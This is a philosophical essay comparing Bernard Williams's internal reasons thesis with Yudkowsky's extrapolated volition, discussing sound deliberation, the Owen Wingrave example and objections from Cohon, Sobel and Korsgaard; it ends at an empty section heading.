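# Internal Reasons and Extrapolated Volition: Can What People Would Want Be Reached by Deliberation from What They Want Now?

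## Reasons, motives and two proposals about what a person would want

Internal reasons and extrapolated volition are two accounts of how people's present motives bear on what they have reason to do, or would want after thinking it through. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) held that people have a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead them to it from motives they already have. He called such reasons internal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial intelligence at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than simply on what they ask for. What a person would want under those conditions is their extrapolated volition.

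Williams wanted to know what it takes for an ordinary sentence of the form "A has a reason to do X" to be true, while Yudkowsky wanted a goal for a machine. Their procedures are still much the same in outline. In both, we start with a person as he or she actually is, imagine some course of thought, and look at where it ends up. How similar the procedures are beyond that depends on which changes to the person each one allows and on what its result amounts to.

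### Reasons that explain and reasons that count in favour

A dinner guest is about to tell a joke. The joke is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but it will embarrass someone at the table, which is a reason not to. Philosophers call such considerations normative reasons. They count for or against an action, and one can outweigh another, so the guest may have a good reason to tell a joke that, all things considered, he ought to keep to himself. If he tells it anyway, it may be because he has drunk too much wine, which explains his action but does not count in favour of it.

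The joke, though not the wine, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which also distinguishes motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which a person acts. If the guest spoke up because the joke was funny, the same fact both favoured the action and motivated him to do it.

The dispute that Williams began is about reasons that count in favour of an action. His claim limits what can count in favour of a person's doing something, whether or not the person ever does it. It can be mistaken for the truism that nobody does anything intentionally without some motive, but it is much stronger.

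### Williams's condition

In *Internal and external reasons*, the paper that started the debate, Williams distinguished two ways of reading "A has a reason to do X." On the internal reading, the sentence is false unless A has some motive that doing X would serve. On the external reading, it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams concluded that external statements, once clearly isolated, are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

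In Williams's last and preferred wording, from 2001, A has a reason to do something "only if there is a sound deliberative route from A's subjective motivational set" to A's doing it. The motivational set, or S, includes a person's desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation, none of which need be selfish. A sound deliberative route is, roughly, reasoning or imagining that starts from S, relies on no false beliefs and leads A to be motivated to act. Reasons internalism is the thesis that all reasons for action meet this condition.

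The words "only if" state a condition that must hold for A to have a reason, but leave open whether that condition is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) says that readers often miss this and take Williams to have defined what a reason is, though it also finds signs that he privately held the stronger view.

Externalists deny the condition, holding that at least some reasons apply to a person even though no sound deliberation from that person's motives would arrive at them. They can still accept that reasons and motives usually go together. A separate Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action* (2008), points out that an externalist can attribute the connection to desires or dispositions that some people have and others lack.

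The dispute is heated because it bears on morality. Anyone who tells a bank robber that he should not rob banks usually means, among other things, that he has a reason not to. The encyclopedia's entry on Williams uses the robber to show that, if the internal reasons thesis is true, he has no such reason when he cares about nothing that leaving banks alone would achieve and no sound deliberation would bring him to care. One can reply that very few robbers are like that, since most want affection, respect or a place in society, and there is very probably a deliberative route from any of these wants to leaving banks alone. The reply is fair, but it still makes the reason depend on what the robber happens to want, and on the traditional understanding nobody can escape a moral demand by not caring about it.

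Someone who accepts Williams's condition can still call robbery wrong. It is harder for them to believe both that agents always have a reason not to act wrongly and that some acts are wrong for everybody, whatever they want. If reasons vary with motives, one of these beliefs must be false, unless deliberation would lead all agents to the same motives no matter where they began. Michael Smith is among the philosophers who have thought it would. He expects fully informed people who had resolved the conflicts among their own desires to converge on the same desires. Richard Joyce replies that the desires they end with depend on the ones they started with.

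Williams wrote the paper for a series of meetings on rationality that the British Thyssen Philosophy Group held in the 1970s. According to Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, it was one of twelve papers in the series, and Williams framed it partly as a response to Martin Hollis, who had written about the relation of desire to reason. The paper appeared in 1979, but most people read the 1981 reprint, which leaves out the references to Hollis and so makes the paper look free-standing rather than part of an existing discussion. According to *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter on Williams's view, the paper has a fair claim to have drawn more responses from distinguished philosophers than anything else he published.

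Williams tried three times to clarify his view. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, first published in 1989, Williams (1995) conceded that something about the view, or his ways of expressing it, easily led to misunderstanding. He restated it to say that A has a reason only if A "could reach the conclusion" to act by a sound deliberative route from existing motivations. The 2001 wording comes from a postscript to the paper as reprinted in Millgram's *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*. It requires only that such a route exist, not that A could follow it. It is hard to know how much weight Williams put on the change, but it matters when considering machines that might follow a line of thought further than the person could.

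Readers still disagree about what sort of claim this is. T. M. Scanlon and many others take it as a normative claim, a test people might apply when asking what they have reason to do. Queloz thinks this misreads Williams. People deliberating about what they owe to others think about the others and don't inspect their own motives, which would be somewhat self-absorbed. On Queloz's reading, the condition describes, from the outside, what must be the case for a statement about someone's reasons to be true. A person can then have a reason in virtue of something in S without ever thinking about S. The textual evidence favours Queloz, since Williams wrote in 2001 that a person who thinks "that is a reason for me" need not add "in virtue of my S".

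### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky began from a puzzle about helping. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. Someone who knows all this and gives Fred box A because he asked for it has not helped him.

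A person's extrapolated volition (EV) is what that person would want with more knowledge, more thought, and better self-understanding and self-control. To work it out, one would start from the person's actual mind, or a good model of it, and imagine it changing in those ways.

People make short extrapolations every day without noticing. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition*, a page on a web forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. Bringing the lemonade is a guess at what the friend would want if he knew that. Other extrapolations are very long. In the 2004 essay, Fred reappears as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question for him is how to write the code of a safe one. He would need years of teaching and would have to answer moral questions that he does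 not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the man he would become.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an advanced AI do this for humanity as a whole and act on what the extrapolated volitions agree on. Agreement requires that many people's extrapolated wishes point strongly the same way, with no strong opposition from the rest, so a majority alone is not enough. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone, so extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might still differ about the best pizza toppings, and the AI should then leave the toppings alone.

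Yudkowsky's essay of May 2004 was about Friendliness, his term for the objective that designers ought to give a very powerful AI. He thought that choosing the objective was easier than designing a framework that could hold one without automatically wiping out the human species. The later statement is more cautious about using CEV in practice. It keeps CEV as the ideal use of a superintelligence that its makers can direct with complete confidence, but advises against it for the first advanced AI, which should have a more limited task.

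Extrapolated volition is also the name of a theory of ethics. It holds that when people ask what is right, they are asking, insofar as the question is meaningful, what an idealized version of themselves would want. Yudkowsky treats this theory and CEV, the proposal for an AI, as closely related but separate. Someone could think CEV is a sensible goal for an AI, because it is fair or because people with different values could agree on it in advance, without having an opinion about what "right" means.

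### Three theses under one name

Williams and the literature on extrapolated volition use the word "internalism" in different senses. There are at least three theses to distinguish, and the bank robber example can illustrate all of them.

According to reasons internalism, whether the robber has a reason to leave the bank alone depends on his existing motivations (his S) and on what he would be motivated to do after deliberating soundly from them.

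Motivational internalism, which some philosophers call judgment internalism, is about the robber's own moral judgments. It holds that if he sincerely judges that robbing the bank is wrong, he is at least somewhat moved not to rob it. This implies nothing about whether the judgment is true, or about a robber who has never made it. Reasons internalism, by contrast, applies to everyone, including that robber.

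Universal persuasiveness is the idea that a valid moral argument would persuade any rational mind. On this view, a valid argument against robbing banks must be able to persuade the robber. The LessWrong page calls this "moral internalism" and rejects it. Its counterexample is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could follow every moral argument correctly and still go on making paperclips. Yudkowsky had made the general point in a post of 26 June 2008. As MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments* summarizes it, minds are physical processes, so it is possible in theory to specify a mind that draws any conclusion from a given argument.

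Defenders of extrapolated volition reject "moral internalism", but that does not make it an externalist theory in Williams's sense, because a reasons internalist may accept universal persuasiveness or reject it. Williams, like them, did not believe in it. He asked whether one can show that a person with only egoistic motives is irrational in not pursuing other ends, and answered "Not necessarily". Kant thought that anyone who deliberated correctly would come to recognize the demands of morality, whatever S they started with, and Williams classed this view as a limiting case of internalism.

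Whether someone is an internalist or an externalist here depends on their view of reasons. Someone who says that the paperclip maximizer has a reason to stop, even though no deliberation from its goal would lead it to stop, is an externalist. If they say instead that stopping would be right but that the machine has no reason to do it, they may well be an internalist. The LessWrong account is about the word "right", and as it stands it is consistent with either view.

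Extrapolated volition starts from an actual mind, which is a reason to call it internalist in Williams's sense. But Fred may have to become smarter, and more like the person he wishes he were, before the procedure can produce an answer, and it is not obvious that every step in that change is deliberation from his own motives. Some steps might instead amount to replacing him with someone who has better motives.

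If the externalists are right, some people have reasons that no sound deliberation from their motives would reach. If extrapolated volition keeps to such deliberation, an AI could extrapolate what those people would want without error and still arrive at wants that take no account of those reasons. Whether that would be a fault in the procedure or only a limit on what to expect from it depends partly on what its result is meant to be.

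## How Williams gets from existing motives to reasons

Whether an extrapolation keeps to deliberation from a person's own motives depends on what counts as a motive and as deliberation. Williams understood both broadly. In the first half of *Internal and external reasons*, he started with a very simple model of reasons and corrected it until he had four propositions that he thought were true of all internal reasons.

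### The sub-Humean model

On the simple model, A has a reason to do X if and only if A has some desire that doing X will satisfy. If Anna wants coffee and the café on the corner sells it, she has a reason to go there. People sometimes attribute this model to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who denied that reason alone can give anyone a motive. Williams thought Hume's views were more complicated, so he called the model "sub-Humean".

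He kept one feature of it, which he put as his first proposition: a statement about someone's internal reasons is false if the person's S contains nothing of the appropriate kind. He took this to be true by the definition of "internal", and an externalist can accept it.

Williams thought the rest of the model too crude. It counts every desire as a source of reasons, however the person acquired it, and it recognizes almost no way for an action to serve a desire except by causing what the person wants. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, gives the usual objection to the first fault, that people in a state of massive confusion can acquire desires irrationally and that such desires do not supply reasons. Williams himself objected only to desires that rest on false belief, and set imprudent and deviant desires aside as raising different issues.

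### Gin and petrol

A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it?

Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and much more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if the man does drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain his action as something he did for a reason. The explanation would have had exactly the same form if the bottle had contained gin. Williams held that any reason for action must be one that people could sometimes act on, so that it would then help explain what they did. One might therefore ignore the oddity and say that the man has a reason to drink.

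In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the man has a motivating reason but no normative one. Parfit (1997) describes a similar case, in which someone jumps into a canal because of a belief. The belief supplies a motivating reason, but there is no normative reason to jump. Some commentators suppose that Williams overlooked this distinction, which Thomas Nagel had drawn in 1970. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks this unlikely, and what Williams says about the petrol supports Finlay's view.

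Williams decided that the man has no reason to drink. To say otherwise would imply that internal reasons only explain behaviour and have nothing to do with the agent's rationality, and people would then look for another kind of reason that does. He also thought that a man should be able to conclude, by deliberating, whatever others can correctly say about his reasons.

This leads to the second proposition, that an element of S gives no reason for an action if the element depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the action would serve it. Either clause can explain why the man has no reason to drink the petrol, depending on which desire is meant. If he desires to drink what is in this bottle, he does so only because he falsely believes it contains gin, so the first clause applies. If he desires gin, he would still want it after smelling the petrol, and the desire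 might give him a reason to look in the cupboard for another bottle. But he is wrong to believe that drinking from this one would satisfy it, so the second clause applies. Yudkowsky's Fred makes the same kind of mistake when he asks for the wrong box.

The clause about desires that depend on false belief can remove much more than a wish for a drink. A man might spend twenty years trying to ruin a cousin who he wrongly believes cheated his father. If his hatred depends on that belief, the project that has organized his life gives him no reason to act. Williams set no limit on how much of a person's S the clause could remove.

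Williams still says that the drinker acts rationally relative to his false belief. Baize (2012), in *Bernard Williams's Internalism*, draws the same distinction with the example of a person who wrongly believes that someone has knocked at the door. It makes sense for this person to open it, although there is nobody to let in. As Baize points out, Williams repeated in his later papers that a decision resting on a false belief gives no reason, so Williams's account cannot be a theory of what it makes sense to do in light of one's beliefs, true or false.

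### Reasons a person does not know about

The man with the petrol wrongly believes that he has a reason to drink it. Presumably he also has a reason not to drink it, since he does not want to poison himself, but he is unaware of that reason. Williams's third proposition is that people can believe false statements about their own internal reasons and be ignorant of true ones. In Parfit's canal example, someone who has not noticed that the water is frozen likewise has a reason not to jump in without knowing it.

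A can be unaware of a reason because A does not know some fact. If knowing the fact would dispose A to act, because of something in A's S, we can say that A has a reason to act and is unaware of it. But Williams added that the fact's relevance to what A is doing has to be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we should say only that A *would* have a reason if A knew the fact. He did not try to say exactly when each description applies, though he thought it must have to do with whether the ignorance helps to explain what A actually does. The petrol case clearly meets this condition, since the man lifts the glass because he does not know what is in it.

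Some readings of Williams omit this restriction. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith take Williams to mean that people's reasons depend on the desires they would form if they had all the relevant information and fully exercised their imagination. Lillehammer likewise reads him as requiring desires that don't rest on ignorance of relevant facts. *Internal Reasons and the Ought-Implies-Can Principle* (Anomaly 2008) illustrates what such a reading would imply. The physician Hippocrates would have had a reason to prescribe penicillin to the victims of a bacterial plague in 430 BCE, because he would have prescribed it if he had fully understood the antibiotic properties of certain fungi in the forests of Greece. Anomaly finds this absurd and concludes that a person must have at least minimal access to the information on which a reason depends.

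Anomaly seems right about what Williams meant, but cites rather weak evidence for it. Williams's view that people sometimes act with an awareness of their reasons shows only that some reasons are accessible. The remark about close and immediate facts is better evidence, because Williams would say that someone like Hippocrates would have had a reason if he had known. The proposed link with explanation helps less. In a way, not knowing about penicillin does explain why Hippocrates prescribed something else. A historian would start from what Hippocrates believed about disease rather than list every cure not yet found, but that may only show which explanations historians find interesting.

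Williams therefore discounted whatever in S depends on false belief, however deep it goes, but he let unknown truths generate reasons only when they are close to the agent's situation. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer is far from the facts that bear on his question about AI.

People can also be unaware of their reasons because they do not always know what is in their own S. A woman who does not realize how much she wants her brother's good opinion may have a reason to telephone him without knowing it, because telephoning would be a sensible response if she recognized that desire. But an unconscious motive can also explain an action without giving any reason for it. Williams required the action to be rationally related to the motive, which means, roughly, that the action has to be a possible answer to a deliberative question that arises partly from the motive.

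Williams gave no example, but compulsive hand-washing can serve as one. Suppose a man washes his hands twenty times a day because of guilt he does not know he feels. The guilt explains the washing, but if he became aware of it and asked how to put right what he had done, washing his hands would not be an answer, because it is only a symbolic response to the guilt. The same guilt might well give him a reason to apologize.

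### What belongs to S

Williams used "desire" as a formal label for anything in S, and warned that the label could make one forget that S contains more than desires in the ordinary sense. Queloz suggests that he kept using the term largely because he was replying to Hollis. S also contains dispositions of evaluation, such as a habit of judging furniture by how well it is made; patterns of emotional reaction, such as being ashamed of arriving late; loyalties to particular people; and projects the person is committed to, such as a half-written book. Having a need does not by itself put it in S, which raises a problem about people who take no interest in what they need.

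Williams ended the paper with a problem about public goods that shows how much can depend on what else is in S. Each member of a group has an egoistic reason to want some good, and the group will get it only if enough of them contribute. A member has an egoistic reason to contribute only if his own contribution might make the difference, so he has none if he is reasonably sure that enough others will contribute, or that too few will. But someone with a sense of fairness can reason that somebody has to contribute, that there is no reason to leave out any particular person, and that therefore everybody should. Williams saw nothing irrational in having such a motive, and this person's reason to contribute is as internal as the egoist's, because it starts from their sense of fairness.

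Finlay distinguishes two readings of how much S includes. On the narrower reading, it contains only attitudes that, like desires, are for something and seek its satisfaction. On the wider reading, it also contains bare dispositions to be moved. For example, a woman might have no particular desires about strangers but would want to help on learning that one was in pain. On the wider reading, her S already included that disposition before she learned of the pain. Williams's text gives some support to each reading. He granted that someone who believes family honour to be a reason for action already has an appropriate disposition in his S. Yet he also described deliberation as proceeding *from* the elements of S, and it is hard to see how anyone could deliberate from a mere disposition to be moved.

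Finlay reports that Parfit thought Williams could not have intended the wider reading because it would achieve nothing. Externalists can concede that if deliberation leads us to a decision, we must have been such that it might lead us there. In *Reasons and the form of practical identity*, Ohta similarly considers it vacuous to say that S contains every state that can move a person. Ohta would admit only states whose objects the person has adopted as ends, so a smoker's craving would count only if the smoker had made having a cigarette an aim. This gives the condition more content, but it fits poorly with Williams's list, which includes patterns of emotional reaction, because people do not adopt those patterns as ends.

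I think the list favours the wider reading. Parfit's point weakens the case for that reading, but less than it first appears to.

Even if almost anything in a person can belong to S, the condition still excludes anything the person would reach only by unsound deliberation. But the wider S is, the more the condition's effect depends on what counts as sound deliberation.

### Ways of deliberating

Williams's fourth proposition is that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating. On the sub-Humean model, this would just mean finding out what causes what. Following the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, Williams denied that discovering a means is in itself practical reasoning. Someone who learns that a night train runs to Edinburgh, for example, has learned a fact about trains. A traveller who wants to get there reasons practically when she concludes that the night train would be the cheapest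 or most pleasant way to go, and in doing so she draws on other things in her S, such as a dislike of airports.

Deliberation can also combine aims by ordering them in time. A student who wants both to travel and to qualify as a nurse may see that she can do both if she qualifies first. Sometimes no ordering will help, and a man who wants both to take a job abroad and to stay near his elderly parents may have to consider which matters more to him. Williams insisted that this does not require the two options to provide different amounts of a single commodity, such as happiness.

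A person may also have an aim without knowing what would count as achieving it. Williams's example is someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make for one. If she settles on cards with friends, the card game is itself the entertaining evening, rather than a cause of it in the way that taking a train causes her to be in Edinburgh.

In the 1989 essay Williams added more forms of deliberation, which Anomaly and Baize both quote. A person can find a specific shape for a project that began vaguely, or notice an unexpected similarity. A person can also think of an alternative that had not occurred to anyone, as the man with the elderly parents might by asking to do the new job from home. Williams thought inventing such alternatives was one of the most important things deliberation does.

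Imagination can change S. A couple who long to live in the country may picture a wet February there in detail and find they no longer want to go. Imagination can also create a new desire. Williams allowed that other people's persuasion might prompt such changes, and remarked that these possibilities matter in politics as well as in private life. He concluded that we should not think of S as "statically given". In a later paper on persuasion, which Baize quotes, he rejected the idea that people have a fixed set of preferences and deliberate only to discover what decision theory would derive from it.

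Ohta points out that reflection can therefore create new reasons as well as reveal old ones. A person has the reason if they are able to go through the reasoning, even if they never do. Ohta says that "able" here is not meant in the sense of empirical psychology. But imagination may lead in several directions from the same S. The couple might have dwelt on February or on the garden in June, without holding a false belief in either case. There would then seem to be one sound route to moving and another to staying.

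They can have a reason for each, because for Williams, as with the dinner guest's joke, a person can have a reason to do something without having most reason to do it. Baize departs from this in his example of a Kansas City Royals supporter who is invited to a good friend's wedding and then receives tickets for a World Series game at the same hour. The supporter is so devoted to the team that he could not bring himself to miss the game, and Baize infers that he has no reason to go to the wedding. On Williams's account, the friendship surely still gives him a reason to go, though the game outweighs it, and this is why he might owe his friend an apology.

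### Where deliberation stops

If imagination can add desires and take them away, it is unclear what someone could *not* reach by deliberating. Williams raised this objection himself and agreed that it is unclear. He wanted a theory of practical reasoning to preserve and explain that unclarity. Practical reasoning involves trying things out and imagining them, and he saw "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

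A voter who favours long prison sentences might read a prisoner's memoir, imagine what ten years inside would be like, and change her mind. That is clearly deliberation by Williams's standards. But she might instead start visiting a prison, make friends there, and after some years care about things she would once have dismissed as sentimental. Some of that change would come from thinking and some would just happen to her, and it may be impossible to say where one turned into the other.

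Williams welcomed this result. He thought it was true to what practical reasoning is like, and that "A has a reason" is itself vague in a corresponding way, since one can conceive of the deliberation that leads from A's present S more or less ambitiously. He also thought it did no damage to his view, because it means only that a wider and less definite range of states can count as having a reason than one might have expected. He believed externalists face a greater difficulty, because they have to say precisely what rationality demands when they accuse someone of irrationality for ignoring an external reason. He kept to this position, writing in 1989 that what counts as a sound deliberative route is not fully determinate "even for a given agent at a given time".

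This may be a bigger problem for Williams than he thought. Rachel Cohon, whose objection Finlay reports, says that we need some substantive idea of rational deliberation before we can judge whether an agent's S limits what deliberation can reach. Lillehammer adds that internalism has no determinate content unless it rules out some ways of developing a person's desires as unsound. Williams did rule some out. If Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family want him in the army, had been swept along by their rhetoric, Williams would not have counted that as deliberation.

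A vague boundary can still have clear cases on both sides, so the lack of a sharp line is not in itself an objection. Lillehammer demands an account of what makes the clear cases clear, and internalists with rival standards of soundness give different accounts. Cohon's point is harder to answer. Nobody needs a theory of deliberation to see that the man has no reason to drink petrol. But whether a hardened bank robber has a reason to stop may depend on how much imagining his deliberation is allowed to include, and there the vagueness affects the answer.

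### Necessary, and perhaps sufficient

The sub-Humean model uses "if and only if", which makes serving a desire both necessary and sufficient for having a reason. Williams introduced this formula as the simplest model and went on to correct it. Anomaly lists it among Williams's own statements of his view and mistakenly calls it a careless slip. Anomaly is right, however, that in the position Williams defended, a suitable motive is necessary for having a reason but not sufficient.

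In the 1989 essay, Williams said that a sound deliberative route from A's existing motivations is "at least a necessary condition" of A's having a reason. He added, in a remark that Anomaly quotes, that he thought it sufficient as well, but would not consider the matter there. Some of what he had written ten years earlier also suggests that it is sufficient. For example, he was willing to say that A *has* a reason when A does not know some nearby fact that would move him to act, and he mentioned no further test that A would have to pass. He seems to have believed that such a route is sufficient, though he argued only that it is necessary.

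The weaker claim, that the route is necessary, is enough for Williams's dispute with externalists, since they deny it. Anyone who wants to work out a person's reasons from the person's S needs a further argument, because if the route is merely necessary, finding one shows only that the person may have the reason.

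## The argument that there are no external reasons

Externalists can accept most of what Williams said about internal reasons and add that there are external reasons too. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams considered a man who needs medicine but says consistently and persuasively that he does not care about his health. His doctor may still tell him that he has a reason to take it. Williams thought she may well mean an internal reason, because she assumes that at some level the man must want to be well. If she gave up that assumption and still said that he had a reason, she would have to mean it in an external sense, which Williams doubted was clear.

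### Owen Wingrave

Williams's main example was Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character. All Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tell him that family pride requires him to be one too. Owen hates everything about military life and has no desire that would lead him to join the army. Williams imagined the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join, and standing by this even if they learned that no deliberation from Owen's S would lead him to enlist.

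The supposed reason here is not a moral one, and Williams wanted to keep external reasons separate from morality. Kant's categorical imperatives are moral commands that apply to people whatever they want, whereas a claim about an external reason can concern family honour or a man's health. Williams also did not assume that "there is a reason for Owen to join" means the same as "Owen ought to join".

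### The argument in steps

Williams did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If something is a reason for A to do X, then A could do X for that reason, and the reason would help to explain why A did it.
2. Only something that motivates A can explain what A does intentionally. An external reason statement can be true of A when A has no relevant motive, so its truth alone never explains an action.
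3. A's *believing* the statement could explain the action, because people who believe that something is a reason to act are to some extent motivated to act.
4. For the externalist, A must acquire this belief and the motive that comes with it by considering the matter correctly. The external statement therefore implies that A would be motivated to do X after deliberating rationally, whatever motives A started with.
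5. Deliberation reaches new motives from existing ones. By hypothesis, A has no motive from which to reach this one, since otherwise A would have had an internal reason all along.
6. So it is very plausible that all external reason statements are false.

In step 3, Owen comes to believe that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason for him to enlist. Williams granted that this belief would motivate him, though perhaps not enough to overcome weakness of will. But Owen's S gains a disposition when he acquires the belief, so he now has an internal reason. We therefore cannot use his state of mind after he believes his family's statement to explain what it meant before, when he had no such motive. That is why Williams asked how Owen could *come to* believe the statement.

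One reply is that rational people already have a general disposition to do whatever they believe there is reason to do. If Owen has this disposition, believing that there is a reason to enlist will motivate him even if he had no prior interest in the army.

Williams answered that this only puts off the problem. According to step 4, Owen would have to believe that rational deliberation would motivate him to enlist, and the question was how that belief could be true. A disposition to act on the belief doesn't make it true. Finlay compares the appeal to this disposition to Baron Munchausen's lifting himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If the disposition were enough, Owen could just as well conclude that he had a reason to enlist because his name has four letters.

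The answer works only if step 4 correctly describes what external statements imply. Jay Wallace, whom Finlay quotes, says that externalists use the disposition to explain how beliefs about reasons can motivate people, not to say what those beliefs mean. Many externalists now think that nobody can give an informative analysis of "reason". They can agree that Owen would be moved if he believed his family, but deny that his belief would be about deliberation.

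### Optimism and bluff

Williams also explained why people make external statements if those statements are false. He thought that speakers are often making an "optimistic internal reason claim". They hope that the person has some motive from which deliberation could start, as the doctor may hope about her patient. At other times they mean little more than that things would be better if the person acted differently.

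Williams accepted that people who lack the right motives can rightly be called cruel, selfish or imprudent. But he thought that people who insist on saying "there is a reason for you to do this" are suggesting that anyone who ignores the reason is irrational. He called this suggestion "bluff" when the speaker has given up any claim about where the person's own deliberation would lead.

The Wingraves illustrate the difficulty Williams saw for externalists. An externalist would probably say that the family are wrong when they tell Owen he has a reason to enlist. Their statement should then have the same kind of meaning as a true statement about external reasons. But the family almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist. This seems to count against step 4 as much as against the externalist, because if the Wingraves mean something else by "reason",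 other people may too. Williams defended the step by arguing that an external reason statement can support a charge of irrationality only if it implies that rational deliberation would lead the person to want to act.

But an externalist need not make that charge. John McDowell, who thinks it might take something like a conversion to make a person see certain reasons, objected to the emphasis on irrationality. Williams made a large concession in agreeing that "irrational" had been the wrong crucial word, though he continued to hold, in a passage that Finlay quotes, that a statement about A's reasons should "say something special about A" and not merely apply a general judgment to him. Owen's family would therefore not be bluffing if they accused him of being blind to honour rather than of reasoning badly, though they might still be wrong.

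### Blame

In the 1989 essay, Williams applied his view to blame. Blaming someone for not doing something ordinarily implies that they had a reason to do it. If all reasons are internal, some of the people we blame had no such reason. Skorupski (2009), in *Internal Reasons and the Scope of Blame*, describes the claim that there are only internal reasons as the main thrust of Williams's critique of modern morality.

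According to Williams, blame can still make sense because it often works "proleptically", treating as already true something that it may help to bring about. Suppose a man never visits his sick aunt, and his sister tells him that he had every reason to go. He cares little about the aunt, but he wants his sister's respect, and her anger may lead him to think about the aunt's loneliness and begin to mind it. He will then have the kind of reason to visit that his sister said he had. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, examines how this desire for another person's respect makes blame effective.

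But as Queloz notes, such a claim is not true when the speaker makes it. The sister said that her brother *had* a reason to visit, and a motive he acquires next month cannot make it true that he had one last month. One might answer that he did have an internal reason, because he wanted her respect all along and could have kept it by visiting. But that reason concerned his sister, and she was blaming him for neglecting one that concerned his aunt.

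Williams has a better answer, based on the vagueness of deliberation. Bagley points out in *Properly Proleptic Blame* that sound deliberation from a person's existing attitudes may lead to any of several conclusions, which weigh the same considerations differently. It may then be indeterminate how far the aunt's loneliness was already a reason for the nephew. If so, his sister's words were not plainly false when she said them, and blaming him may help to settle the matter. This answer doesn't cover people who don't care what anyone thinks of them and have nothing in their S that blame could appeal to. On Williams's view, it will usually be false that such people had a reason to act better, and telling them that they did is unlikely to change them.

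Queloz also quotes Williams's 2001 comparison of the internalist to an imaginative and informed adviser who takes seriously the words "If I were you". Such an adviser tries to work out what counts as a reason for the other person, rather than just reporting what would count as one for herself. The doctor could advise her patient in this way, but the Wingraves do not try to do so with Owen.

### What can explain an action

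*Are External Reasons Impossible?* (Cohon 1986) argues that step 2 sounds obvious only because "motivates" has two meanings. In the ordinary sense, what motivates people is whatever in their minds causes them to act, and any explanation of Owen's enlisting must mention that cause. But external reasons are independent of a person's S, so step 2 rules them out only if "something that motivates" means "an element of S". In that sense the step is controversial, and Williams gave no argument for it.

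Cohon thinks it is probably false as well. A man packs a lunch, as he does every evening, although he knows he will eat in a restaurant the next day. He fails to make the connection. A woman under a posthypnotic suggestion fetches pencil and paper and works out a sum in compound interest. Both act intentionally and their actions have explanations, but according to Cohon neither action serves anything in the agent's S.

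Cohon anticipates the reply that habit and hypnosis are not reasons, and that Williams was concerned with explanations that give a person's reasons. She agrees that externalists need examples of unquestionably rational action, and that habit and hypnosis do not provide them. These cases show only that Williams needed an argument for step 2.

Internal reasons can also exist without moving anyone. The man who is about to drink petrol has an internal reason to put the glass down even while he feels no inclination to do so. If a reason had to explain action just by existing, this one would fail too. The difference, as Cohon says, is that the man's S contains something from which the motive could later come, whereas Owen's does not. But the two sides disagree about whether a reason must have such a source.

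Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, finds a similar fault in step 1, which he calls the explanation condition. The strength of the condition depends on what it means to say that A *could* act for the reason. If it means only that A would do so in some possible circumstances, an externalist can easily accept the condition. A woman who has no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery, so considerations in favour of counting them would meet it.

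One can exclude the surgery by requiring that A could act for the reason *after deliberating soundly from A's existing S*, but this requirement is reasons internalism itself. Sobel concludes that the explanation condition is either too weak to support internalism or identical to it. Williams called the condition one of two fundamental motivations for his view, and the other an application of the same point. If Sobel is right, Williams has almost no argument left for internalism.

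In a concession to Williams, Sobel sees no appeal in accepting the weak version and rejecting the strong one, because that would tie good reasons to what people might do after *bad* deliberation. His argument overlooks changes that are neither good nor bad deliberation, such as a moral upbringing or the kind of conversion McDowell has in mind. An externalist can say that people become able to act on some reasons through changes like these.

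### What practical reason can do

Christine Korsgaard asks what justifies Williams's step 5. In her terms, "content skepticism" is the doubt that reason alone can tell anyone what to do, and "motivational skepticism" is the doubt that it can move anyone to do it. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that motivational skepticism always presupposes content skepticism.

Suppose Kant was right that reasoning alone can show that everyone must keep their promises. People who reasoned correctly would then be moved to keep them, insofar as they were rational, whatever they had wanted beforehand. So anyone who says that no reasoning could move a person who does not already care about promises must think that reasoning alone cannot show that everyone must keep them. According to Korsgaard, Hume and Williams gave no independent argument for this.

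Williams later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with her paper. He could say this because he counted Kant as an internalist. If everyone can be moved by correct reasoning about promises, that capacity belongs to everyone's S, and the resulting reasons are internal. This is consistent with internalism, but it removes much of the argument's force against morality. The bank robber may have a reason to leave the bank alone, and whether he does depends on what practical reason can establish.

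Cohon's complaint about the vagueness of deliberation also applies to step 5. With no fixed limits on what counts as rational, Williams could not rule out a rational process that produces a new motive without deriving it from an old one.

### Finlay's other reading

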